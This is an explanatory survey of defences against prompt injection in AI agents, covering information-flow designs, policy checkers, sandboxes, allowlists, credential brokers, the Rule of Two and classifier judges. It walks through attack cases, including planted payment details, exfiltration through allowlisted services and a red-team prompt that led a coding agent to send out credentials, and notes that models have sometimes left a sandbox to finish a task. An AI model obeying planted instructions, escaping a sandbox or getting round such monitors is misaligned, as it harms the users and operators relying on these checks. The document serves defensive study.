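Suppose the manager, the finance team and the lawyers may read a contract, while the manager, the finance team and the supplier may read an invoice. Only the manager and the finance team may then read a summary of both. The software works this out from the labels alone, without judging how much of either document the summary contains. This is cautious, since the supplier may not read the summary even if it contains nothing from the contract.

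Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for tool calls. An agent may take an action with serious consequences only if both the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. It may send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule does not stop an injection from hijacking the agent, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

To avoid the losses of the literal Biba rule, FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model. When a search returns a list of emails, the planning model still receives the trusted fields, but a variable replaces each untrusted one. If the next step depends on a variable's contents, the planning model can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For the calendar task, the query is whether there is a meeting request, and the answer must be yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an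 instruction into it, so a company may decide to let the planning model act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes to the calendar without its contents passing through the planning model.

FIDES can also apply different rules to different arguments of one call. Its designers give the example of a message whose recipient must come from a trusted source but whose text need not. The same approach would suit the invoice, where the account number would have to come from a trusted source but the payment reference would not. But Costa and colleagues say the policies in their AgentDojo tests did not check tool arguments, so those results are not evidence that FIDES catches attack (b).

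All of this depends on correct labels. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but no company knows in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted.

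### Progent and ClawGuard

CaMeL and FIDES both require a company to rebuild its agent around a new planner. Progent, from a team mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, sits between an existing agent and its tools and examines only the calls. Its rules allow or forbid a tool under conditions on the arguments. For the invoice, the rules might be:

```
allow search_inbox
allow send_payment when to in REGISTERED_ACCOUNTS and amount <= 5000
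```

Progent checks each call against the "forbid" rules, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Neither rule here covers sending email, so attack (a) fails. The agent receives an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue the user's task.

Writing such rules for every request by hand would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. It may propose changes later, when the agent learns more. This creates an obvious opening, because by then the model drafting the rules has read whatever the attacker planted. Progent closes it with a mathematical comparison. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

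A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked, unless the user approves the change or a rule the user set in advance permits it. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for calls that only the new policy allows.

In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes to allow the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and Progent accepts the restriction immediately. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model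 follows it and proposes to allow the forwarding, the solver detects that this would expand the policy, and the approver can refuse. Only 6% of the policy changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions, so a human approver would have few requests to review.

The comparison ensures that permissions do not grow unnoticed, but it does not check whether the remaining permissions are right. Suppose the first policy allows payments to any account, because the manager did not name one. If the drafting model then reads the attacker's email and restricts payments to the attacker's account, the new policy is narrower than the old one and Progent accepts it. Shi and colleagues say they do not defend against attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The company's protection against (b) is the permanent rule about registered accounts, which somebody has to write by hand. Progent applies permanent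 rules first, and rules drafted for a single task cannot override their prohibitions.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects agents running on the OpenClaw framework. Before the first tool call, the agent's model drafts a list of the websites, files and commands the task requires, for the user to correct or approve. Separate base rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, apply to every task, and neither the model nor the user can relax them. ClawGuard then allows each call, blocks it or refers it to the user. If a call touches several resources, the strictest verdict applies. The system automatically refers disguised commands, such as encoded text, to the user.

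Agents can load "skills", which are files of instructions and scripts that other people have published. ClawGuard asks a language model whether a new skill is safe, so this part of its defence lacks the advantage of a check that text cannot persuade. A skill's author can try to write one that the model will approve. ClawGuard's rules on individual calls still apply afterwards, so a mistaken approval need not lead to harm.

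### ROPE

The rule that payments may go only to registered accounts is too strict if the manager types a new account number into the request, and too loose if the manager wants one particular supplier paid. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the task determine where each value may come from.

ROPE starts from a fixed list of the tools that change something and the arguments through which they could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each of these arguments has a default rule. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request, some facts about the user's account and the list, and adjusts the rules where the request calls for it. It never sees content that the agent retrieves. A rule can accept values from three trusted origins:

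- the user's request and the user's own verified identity;
- a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as emails from a particular colleague's verified address;
- the user's own protected records, such as past orders.

While the agent works, a separate program records the origin of everything it reads. ROPE allows a tool call only if every sensitive argument passes the rule set for it. A rule about origin requires the argument's whole value to appear in a text from an accepted origin. A trusted document that mentions notevil.com does not make evil.com acceptable, because the match must cover the whole name.

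If the manager simply asks the assistant to pay the supplier, a suitable rule accepts an account number only if it appears in the request or in the company's protected records. The attacker's number appears in neither, so ROPE blocks the payment. If the manager says to use the account number in the supplier's email, the rule accepts values from the supplier's authenticated address. It still rejects a number sent by a stranger pretending to be the supplier. It would not stop a thief who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox, because the thief's email would pass authentication.

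Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write cannot reach an argument protected by an origin rule, and that rewording this text cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value. The proofs assume that the platform records origins correctly, that the protected records are clean at the start and that the list of dangerous arguments is complete. Even if these assumptions hold, an injection could still lead the agent to pay a different registered supplier, because that supplier's account number also has an accepted origin.

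This strictness can also block legitimate actions. In one test case, a user asks an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. There is no attack, but ROPE refuses the payment because the payee's account number appears only in the bill, which ROPE treats as text that anyone could have written. This is the same problem as with the new supplier, and no rule about origins can solve it, because a genuine account number and a planted one would arrive by the same route.

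### What the designers report

The table gives the designers' own results, except for the CaMeL figures, which come from Narisetty and colleagues' summary. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which agents often have to change their plans partway through a task.

| Design | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with the defence | User tasks completed, without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
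| CaMeL | AgentDojo, o3 | None with CaMeL, within its threat model | 84% → 77% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little changed |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 49.6% → 0.3% | 46.7% → 36.7% |

CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points is small for such a strict design, though it also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The FIDES completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. An ordinary agent under the same checks completed 42% of tasks, so hiding untrusted data recovered about eight of the percentage points lost to the checks. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the gain was 16 points, because o1 was better at working with variables whose contents it could not see. Many of the remaining failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read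 a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The Progent figure comes from a test that automatically approved every expansion of the policy, which made attacks harder to stop. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed, and zero when a human carefully reviewed each expansion. But the test was easier than the full benchmark because Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that try to make the agent recommend a different hotel, which Progent does not claim to stop. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

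Attacks from AgentDojo may no longer be hard enough to show what outside checks add. When Zhao and colleagues ran versions of them against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no added defence, none succeeded, so ClawGuard could not improve the result. ClawGuard made a larger difference on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides attacks in tool descriptions, where genuine instructions normally appear. It cut the average attack success rate across five models from about 38% to about 11%. Zhao and colleagues also claim a perfect defence on three benchmarks of hostile web and file content, but their table shows defence rates of 99.08% and 99.82% for two models on one of them. In all these tests, the software automatically refused every call that it would normally ask the user about, whereas real users would approve some of those calls, including some they shouldn't.

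Ma and colleagues also ran the older designs on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini. With no attack present, Progent completed 6.7% of tasks and CaMeL completed none. They are a rival team and chose the set-up, but the drop is too large for that alone to explain. It suggests that AgentDojo's more predictable tasks overstate how well systems work when they fix their rules or plans early. ROPE's result depends on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. With Gemini 3 Flash as the router, attack success rose from 0.3% to 5.8% because the router relaxed too many of the default rules, even though it had read nothing hostile. Forbidding routers to relax the defaults brought attack success to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3% of tasks.

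Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks from the standard set that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks and every model they tried. In 23, the agent's reply to the user recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting, so there was no tool call to block. In seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by content that an attacker could write. In the other 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate destination. For example, one user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague named Alice. The article contained an order to send Alice a link to a suspicious website, and the agent did so in a separate message. ROPE allowed the message because the user had named Alice as the recipient and ROPE had no rule for judging what the message said.

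## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

ROPE let the suspicious link through to Alice because nobody had written a rule about what a message may say. Any design that checks individual actions depends on somebody foreseeing the harmful ones. A company can rely less on that foresight by removing access before the task starts. An assistant that cannot open the confidential files cannot forward them, even if the email is convincing and the rules are incomplete.

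Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training has made failures less likely, but the potential damage grows as companies give agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and now its developers routinely grant that access. If training makes hijackings ten times rarer but each does ten times more damage, the expected loss stays the same.

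Limits on access also work when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into the coding agent Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps, but it also told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, and Anthropic concludes that only blocking the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file would have stopped the attack.

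Engineers have several such controls, and each interrupts a different step of an attack.

| Control | Step it interrupts | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Opening or changing files | Code the assistant runs cannot open the confidential files |
| List of permitted destinations | Sending data out | That code cannot contact the attacker's server |
| Credential broker | Stealing a password or key for later use | The attacker cannot obtain the bank login |
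| Separate agent identity | Borrowing the user's full access | The file store refuses the assistant, though it would admit the manager |
| Tool gateway | Calling a tool the task does not need | The assistant has no tool for sending files |
| Browser isolation | Carrying data between websites | Text from the company's webmail cannot reach the attacker's site |

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

A sandbox makes the operating system block actions that a program could normally take. Claude Code, which runs on developers' own computers, at first asked the user for permission before every file change, command and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands can read files but can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. Permission requests fell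 by 84%. This figure measures convenience, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

The limits also cover any script or program that a command starts, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The operating system checks every file a script tries to open, whereas a rule on individual tool calls may examine only the command that launches the script.

In September 2025, Windows users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, faced the same choice between approving nearly every command and letting the agent run anything, Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI's later design runs the agent's commands under separate Windows accounts that it creates on the user's computer, with reduced permissions and firewall rules, according to InfoQ (2026). Windows then treats the agent much like another person with a restricted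 login. Codex's network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Anthropic chose a stronger boundary for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because most office workers cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could reach only the folders the user had shared with it, and no component could grant an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside it and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default.

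A boundary protects the user only once it is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a settings file in a downloaded project at startup, and the file triggered a command. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

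A sandbox alone prevents little of the harm the invoice assistant can cause, because most of that harm comes through services it has permission to use. A bank transfer does not touch the local disk, and the operating system cannot distinguish a wrong account number from a right one.

### Permitted destinations

An allowlist, or list of permitted destinations, is meant to stop stolen data from leaving. A proxy (a program that relays network traffic) checks each outgoing request against the list and blocks those to any other destination. It would have blocked the transfer of stolen credentials in Anthropic's exercise if the researcher's address was not on the list.

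But stolen data can also leave through a permitted destination. In a demonstration from the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), described by Help Net Security, Google's coding assistant Antigravity read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent code and cloud key data to an outside address. The address belonged to a service on Antigravity's default allowlist. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* explains that anyone can use that service to create a web address and log the requests it receives.

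Anthropic had the same problem with an allowlist entry it could not remove, because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to Anthropic. Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a destination permits everything that anyone can do there. Its new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key.

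In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Spânu and Shadwell point out two problems with relying on a list of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect a request to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks whether the whole address is already public, using records from a separate crawler that has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can load public addresses automatically. For any other address, it has to find another source or show the user a warning.

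The check works because an address created to carry a secret is unlikely to have appeared on the public web. It would probably have flagged the address that carried the stolen text in EchoLeak. However, OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself. A public page can still contain false information or planted instructions.

### Credentials and identity

A credential broker is a service that keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. It either makes the authenticated request itself or issues a token that works for a limited time and purpose. Anthropic reasons that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or the model. In the Cowork design, the user's credentials stay in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine gets a token for one session, with narrower rights than the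 user's, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. Google applies the same principle in Chrome, where the agent cannot read stored passwords and has to ask the user before Chrome signs in to a site.

A broker prevents theft of the credential but not misuse of it. A hijacked assistant doesn't need the bank password if it can simply ask the broker to make a payment. The protection against the false account number therefore depends on what the token allows. If the bank accepts the token only for registered accounts, the payment to the thief fails. If the bank also sets a daily limit, then the worst possible loss is

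maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

A hijacked assistant with a daily limit of £5,000 can lose the company at most £35,000 if the company checks its accounts every week. The company can work this out without knowing how often the model obeys planted instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Employers expect customers to deceive such workers now and then, so they use software to cap the refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would be subject to and applying the same ones to the agent.

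Token limits are easier to set when the agent has its own identity. If the assistant logs in as the manager, it can open everything the manager can, including the confidential files. If it has its own account, the company can give it access to only the inbox and the accounts system, and can tell from the logs which actions were the assistant's. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have a separate identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a blend. A separate identity carries a risk when many employees share one agent. If the agent's account can open files that some of them have no right to see, those employees can reach the files through the agent, which is the confused deputy problem again.

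### Tool gateways

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets one agent use tools from many suppliers. A tool gateway is a single point through which all these connections pass. A company can use it to decide which tools and functions are available to each agent, attach credentials and keep a record. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies that enforce network and file rules. The proxies can also have a small model scan what a tool returns before the main model reads it. Like any filter, the scan can miss hostile content, but the network and file rules do not depend on a model's judgement.

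Reviewing a tool before connecting it covers only part of the risk. A company can read the code of a tool it installs and pin the version, but a tool on someone else's server can change after approval. A tool can also pass every malware check and still return hostile text. For example, a connector to the code-sharing site GitHub can deliver a project description containing hostile instructions. Anthropic prefers to inspect results as they arrive, because the log of a successful theft shows only an authorised call.

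Limits on a tool's functions also depend on who can see the results. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page for a restrictive ChatGPT setting, advises administrators not to let even a trusted app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see it. A comment on a public project page can leak data just as an email can. Letting the agent read from a trusted app is less dangerous, although another tool could then leak the data it reads.

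### Browsers

Browsers normally prevent a page from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading a page from another, such as the user's bank. A browser agent weakens this separation because it can read and type on both pages. If a hostile page hijacks the agent, the attacker can use it to reach every site where the user is logged in.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google wants to restore the separation. For each task, Chrome keeps a set of origins the agent may read and a set on which it may also click and type. Data from the first set can go only to sites in the second. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This component never receives web page content, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. But it relies partly on a language model, so the boundary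 is less firm than an operating system's. Google's first version is simpler and tracks only the sites on which the agent may both read and act.

For an invoice assistant that works in a browser, the webmail site and the bank would be in the second set. This restriction would stop the assistant from pasting the company's correspondence into the attacker's website, but not from emailing it to the attacker, because the webmail site that shows the hostile message also has a send button. As with Cowork's allowlist, permission to act on a site covers everything the site can do. Chrome is also designed to ask the user before visiting banking sites, sending messages or completing a payment.

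### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules help a company decide which of these powers to remove. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry data out.

An attacker can steal data by planting instructions only if the agent reads the content containing them, has access to data worth stealing and can send that data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

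Users can easily create this combination by accident. MCP encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. Each tool may be harmless alone, but no supplier controls the mixture. Sometimes a single tool has all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public comments from anyone, access private projects and publish changes.

Lockdown Mode removes as much of the third capability as it can. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off features including ChatGPT's agent mode and deep research. Willison (2026) welcomed it, but planted text can still distort an answer, and OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. The setting also does not change Codex's network access.

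The trifecta concerns theft of data, so it fits attack (a) better than attack (b). Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea but covers a wider range of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
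- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

"Changing state" includes making a payment. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own, and a person or "another reliable means of validation" should approve its actions.

The invoice assistant has all three. It reads strangers' emails, can open company files and the accounts system, and can send email and money. Under Meta's rule, the company has three ways to change this.

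| Property removed | What the assistant may still do | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Pay from records that staff have entered and checked | Someone else has to read the invoices |
| [B] Sensitive systems and private data | Read invoices sent to a separate mailbox and reply to them | It cannot pay anyone |
| [C] Changing state or communicating externally | Read everything and prepare a payment | A person has to release the payment |

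The third option keeps the most useful work. The assistant doesn't need the file search to pay an invoice, so the company can remove it. That blocks the order to forward confidential files, but the inbox also holds private messages, so the company must also remove the assistant's ability to email arbitrary addresses. The assistant no longer has the full trifecta, but the false account number still works because the assistant can read the attacker's notice and make a payment. Under the Rule of Two, the payment needs approval. The person approving it should see the new account number next to the one on record, since a request that shows only the supplier's name and the amount would look normal. A program that compares the two numbers could be the other "means of validation", with a person deciding only when they differ.

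This result depends on counting the payment system as sensitive. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled [A] and [C] together as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. A company whose assistant could make payments but not read records could believe it had satisfied the rule, and still pay the thief. Willison noted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple, but the exception seems worthwhile for agents that handle money.

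Splitting the task into two sessions does not solve the problem either. If one session reads the emails and a second, with no access to the inbox, makes the payment, the second still receives the attacker's account number. A two-model design without provenance labels has the same flaw.

### Where the limits run out

The strength of these controls depends on the software that enforces them. Anthropic found that widely used sandboxing tools held up and that the failures came from its own additions, such as the proxy that allowed the Cowork upload. This favours established tools, although every agent product needs some new code to connect them. Isolation itself can fail, as it did in laboratory tests in 2026, and Anthropic says its models have sometimes left a sandbox to complete a task.

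Isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Companies often run security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but this software could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, and acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. An agent's memory creates another gap, because planted text saved in a note or shared folder can return in every later session. A company that applies the Rule of Two to one session at a time could miss this.

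The hardest cases are agents whose work requires all three capabilities. Sometimes a narrower permission is enough. A customer support agent reads strangers' messages, looks up private accounts and sends replies, but the company can verify who wrote and give the agent a token that opens only that customer's account. A hostile customer could then extract only their own data. Narrowing access this way does not work for an assistant that answers all of a manager's email during a holiday. It has to draw on private correspondence to answer strangers, so any limit strict enough to prevent a leak would also prevent it from replying.

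Meta admits that its rule suits background agents poorly when human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The company using the holiday assistant can reduce the possible loss by shortening the list of people the assistant may answer or hiding the most sensitive folders from it. To reduce the loss further, the company has to check each reply or keep agents to low-risk tasks, as official guidance often advises.

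## The case for combining model judgement with outside checks

Limits on access can't determine what the holiday assistant may write in a reply, so something has to judge each reply. Many researchers and companies conclude that neither the model nor the software around it is a sufficient defence on its own, so they ask which decisions should go to fixed rules, which to a model and which to a person.

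Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, set out a detailed version of this view in a March 2026 position paper. They accept that a design that includes a model can't offer a complete guarantee. They point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, but wouldn't obey an order in an unrelated social media post. They argue that an agent should meet at least that standard, so that a successful attack takes knowledge and money rather than one planted sentence.

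### A plan, a policy and four components

Xiang and colleagues separate the plan, which lists the steps for completing a task, from the policy, which sets out what the agent may do along the way. Four components work with them:

- the orchestrator, usually a language model, turns the user's request into a plan and a policy;
- the approver, usually another model, checks that both are reasonable and can consult the user;
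- the executor, also a model, turns the next step into a concrete tool call;
- the policy enforcer, which may be ordinary code or a model, allows or blocks that call.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails. The orchestrator plans to run the tests, read the failure log and change the code, under a policy that limits the agent to the project folder. The executor proposes the test command, the enforcer allows it, and the log comes back. If the log points to a file outside the folder, the orchestrator proposes a new plan and a wider policy, and the approver must accept both before the agent continues.

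CaMeL has no such return path, because it plans once from the user's request. Xiang and colleagues first claim that open-ended tasks need one. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch sales figures from a billing service, but the service has moved to a new web address. With a fixed plan, the agent would repeat the failing request forever. The plan could include branches for errors, but nobody can list every error in advance, and an attacker who controls a tool's result could choose which branch the agent follows. The poor results of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDyn, where plans often have to change, support this claim.

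Revising the plan lets outside text influence it, which CaMeL was designed to prevent. The system then has to distinguish legitimate changes from malicious ones. Code can enforce a ban on writing outside the project folder, but it can't easily determine whether a new web address serves the user's task or brings in a risky source of data. The second claim is therefore that some security decisions need a model, but the system must strictly limit what this model sees and decides. The model should receive a structured record of the proposed change, without the web page or email behind it, and decide only whether the user's task justifies the change.

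The third claim concerns questions that even a perfect model couldn't settle. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only the user knows whether that means emails with a deadline or with a particular label. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the user such questions at the start of a task and learning from the answers, so that fewer questions are needed over time.

### A package recommended by a stranger

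Suppose the tests stop because a component is missing. The agent searches the web and finds a forum page that recommends installing a package, which is code that someone else has published. The advice may be sound, but if an attacker published the package, installing it can immediately run code that sends the developer's passwords to the attacker.

In Xiang and colleagues' proposal, the agent first states each instruction it intends to follow, and the system matches the wording against everything the agent has read. This can show that the instruction to install the package came from the forum and not from the developer. A fixed rule, a limited model or the developer could then decide what happens next.

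| Who decides | Information | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule against outside instructions | Where the instruction came from | Block, whether the package is genuine or malicious |
| Limited model | The request, the steps so far, the proposed installation and its source, but none of the page's text | Allow, because installing a missing component fits the task |
| Developer | The command and its source, plus anything they look up about the package | Allow if the publisher and the code seem trustworthy |

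Persuasive text cannot create an exception to the fixed rule, but the rule would also stop the agent from following good advice. The limited model can reject instructions that are out of place, such as an order to install software while the agent is summarising a report. Before opening a page, the agent can also predict whether that kind of page should contain instructions, and the system can then reject any unexpected ones. However, the record that protects the limited model from persuasive text on the page contains no evidence about whether the package is safe. The developer can look for that evidence, but people often follow instructions they find online without checking them.

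A company can combine a rule, the model's judgement and the developer's review. The rule allows packages that the project already lists, the model rejects installations that don't fit the task, and the developer decides on the few that remain.

Anthropic does something close to this in Claude Code's auto mode. Fixed permission rules apply first, and neither the model nor the developer's request can override an outright prohibition, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. A separate model, the classifier, then judges most of the riskier actions against written guidelines. The default guideline on packages, quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), allows those already declared in the project's own files, provided the agent hasn't edited the list in the same session, and excludes names the agent chose itself. Under this guideline, the classifier should block the forum's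 package unless the developer asked for it by name. Willison found a gap for listed packages with no fixed version number, because an attacker who compromises the publisher can add hostile code to the next release.

### How well people and limited models judge

The developer is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request during a coding session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

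People pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that a person's time is better spent reviewing the plan than each command, and it fits Xiang and colleagues' advice to consult the user early.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that removing tool results keeps planted text away from the classifier, while removing the agent's commentary keeps a misguided agent's justifications from influencing it. In an early test on real work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones, which came from an overeager agent rather than an attacker. In most of the misses that Anthropic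 examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Google's Chrome has a similar judge, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic. It sees only a description of each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. OpenAI's Codex sends actions that would leave its sandbox to a separate reviewing agent. This reviewer is less isolated because it also sees "recent context". Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. They also found ways to mislead it and don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

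A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much these judges add. It covered 72 injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with the reviewer switched on. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts on average without safeguards and in none with auto mode, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, not against either company's judge.

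### Perplexity's layers

Perplexity, which runs a browser agent, described a broader scheme in its reply to a request for information on agent security from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a lightly adapted version of that reply. It recommends filters first, then the trained model, then a system that monitors and confines what the agent does. The last line of defence is ordinary code that enforces, for example, a list of permitted tools or a limit on how often the agent can move money.

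Li and colleagues explain why the filters can't have the final word. If a fraction r of documents contain an attack, and a filter flags a fraction t of the attacks and a fraction f of the harmless documents, the share of alarms that are genuine is

rt / (rt + f(1 − r))

Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless emails. A company that deletes every flagged email would lose about a hundred harmless ones for each attack it stops. The filter is more useful if a flag adds a warning or triggers a closer check, as it does in auto mode.

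Xiang and colleagues argue that at least one security decision needs a model, while Li and colleagues argue that at least one layer must work without a model. The invoice assistant could meet both requirements by using a model to judge whether a change of plan makes sense and ordinary code to refuse any payment to an unregistered account.

### A test with six agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, measured layers of defence separately and together. Paul and Nandy built a system for analysing financial documents in which one agent assigns work to specialist agents, with tasks such as retrieving filings, running calculations and checking compliance. An injection in a filing can hijack the retrieval agent, whose messages the other agents then trust.

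They tested 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each on three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and reported the highest success rate among the three. An attack succeeded if an agent did something outside its role. The undefended system had only written instructions to refuse such requests. To this they added four controls:

- cryptographic signatures on messages between agents, with a record of who contributed to each;
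- checks on everything that enters or leaves an agent, including a classifier that looks for instructions;
- access to only the tools that each agent's role requires;
- a monitor for unusual communication between agents.

| Route of attack | Written instructions only | Best single control | All four controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 8.4% (checks on text) | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 9.5% (checks on text) | 4.6% |
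| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% (signatures) | 1.2% |
| Coordination of the agents | 28% | 4.5% (monitor) | 3.4% |

No single control worked against every attack route. Signatures cut attacks through messages by 91% but left attacks through tool results with a 43% success rate. Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 4.2% figure doesn't match their table, because the weighting that produces 31.2% gives about 3.2% for the combination.

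The result for signatures is also puzzling, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can still sign its own messages. Much of the effect may have come from the record of contributors. Most importantly, the attack texts were fixed. Paul and Nandy had refined them against the written instructions, not the four controls, and they accept that an attacker who adapts may do better.

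### When layers fail together

Critics of "defence in depth" worry that a stack of weak layers can pass for a strong defence. The chance that an attack gets past two layers is

P(past both) = P(past the first) × P(past the second, given that it got past the first)

If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get through. If they fail on the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. The EchoLeak attack used one email to get past a filter, a model and the rules on outgoing links.

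Layers that rely on language models are especially likely to share a weakness. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see tool results, but it and the agent both read the project's file of standing instructions, so anyone who can change that file can influence both. Anthropic also acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent could get past the classifier. Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections, because a model's judgement can vary.

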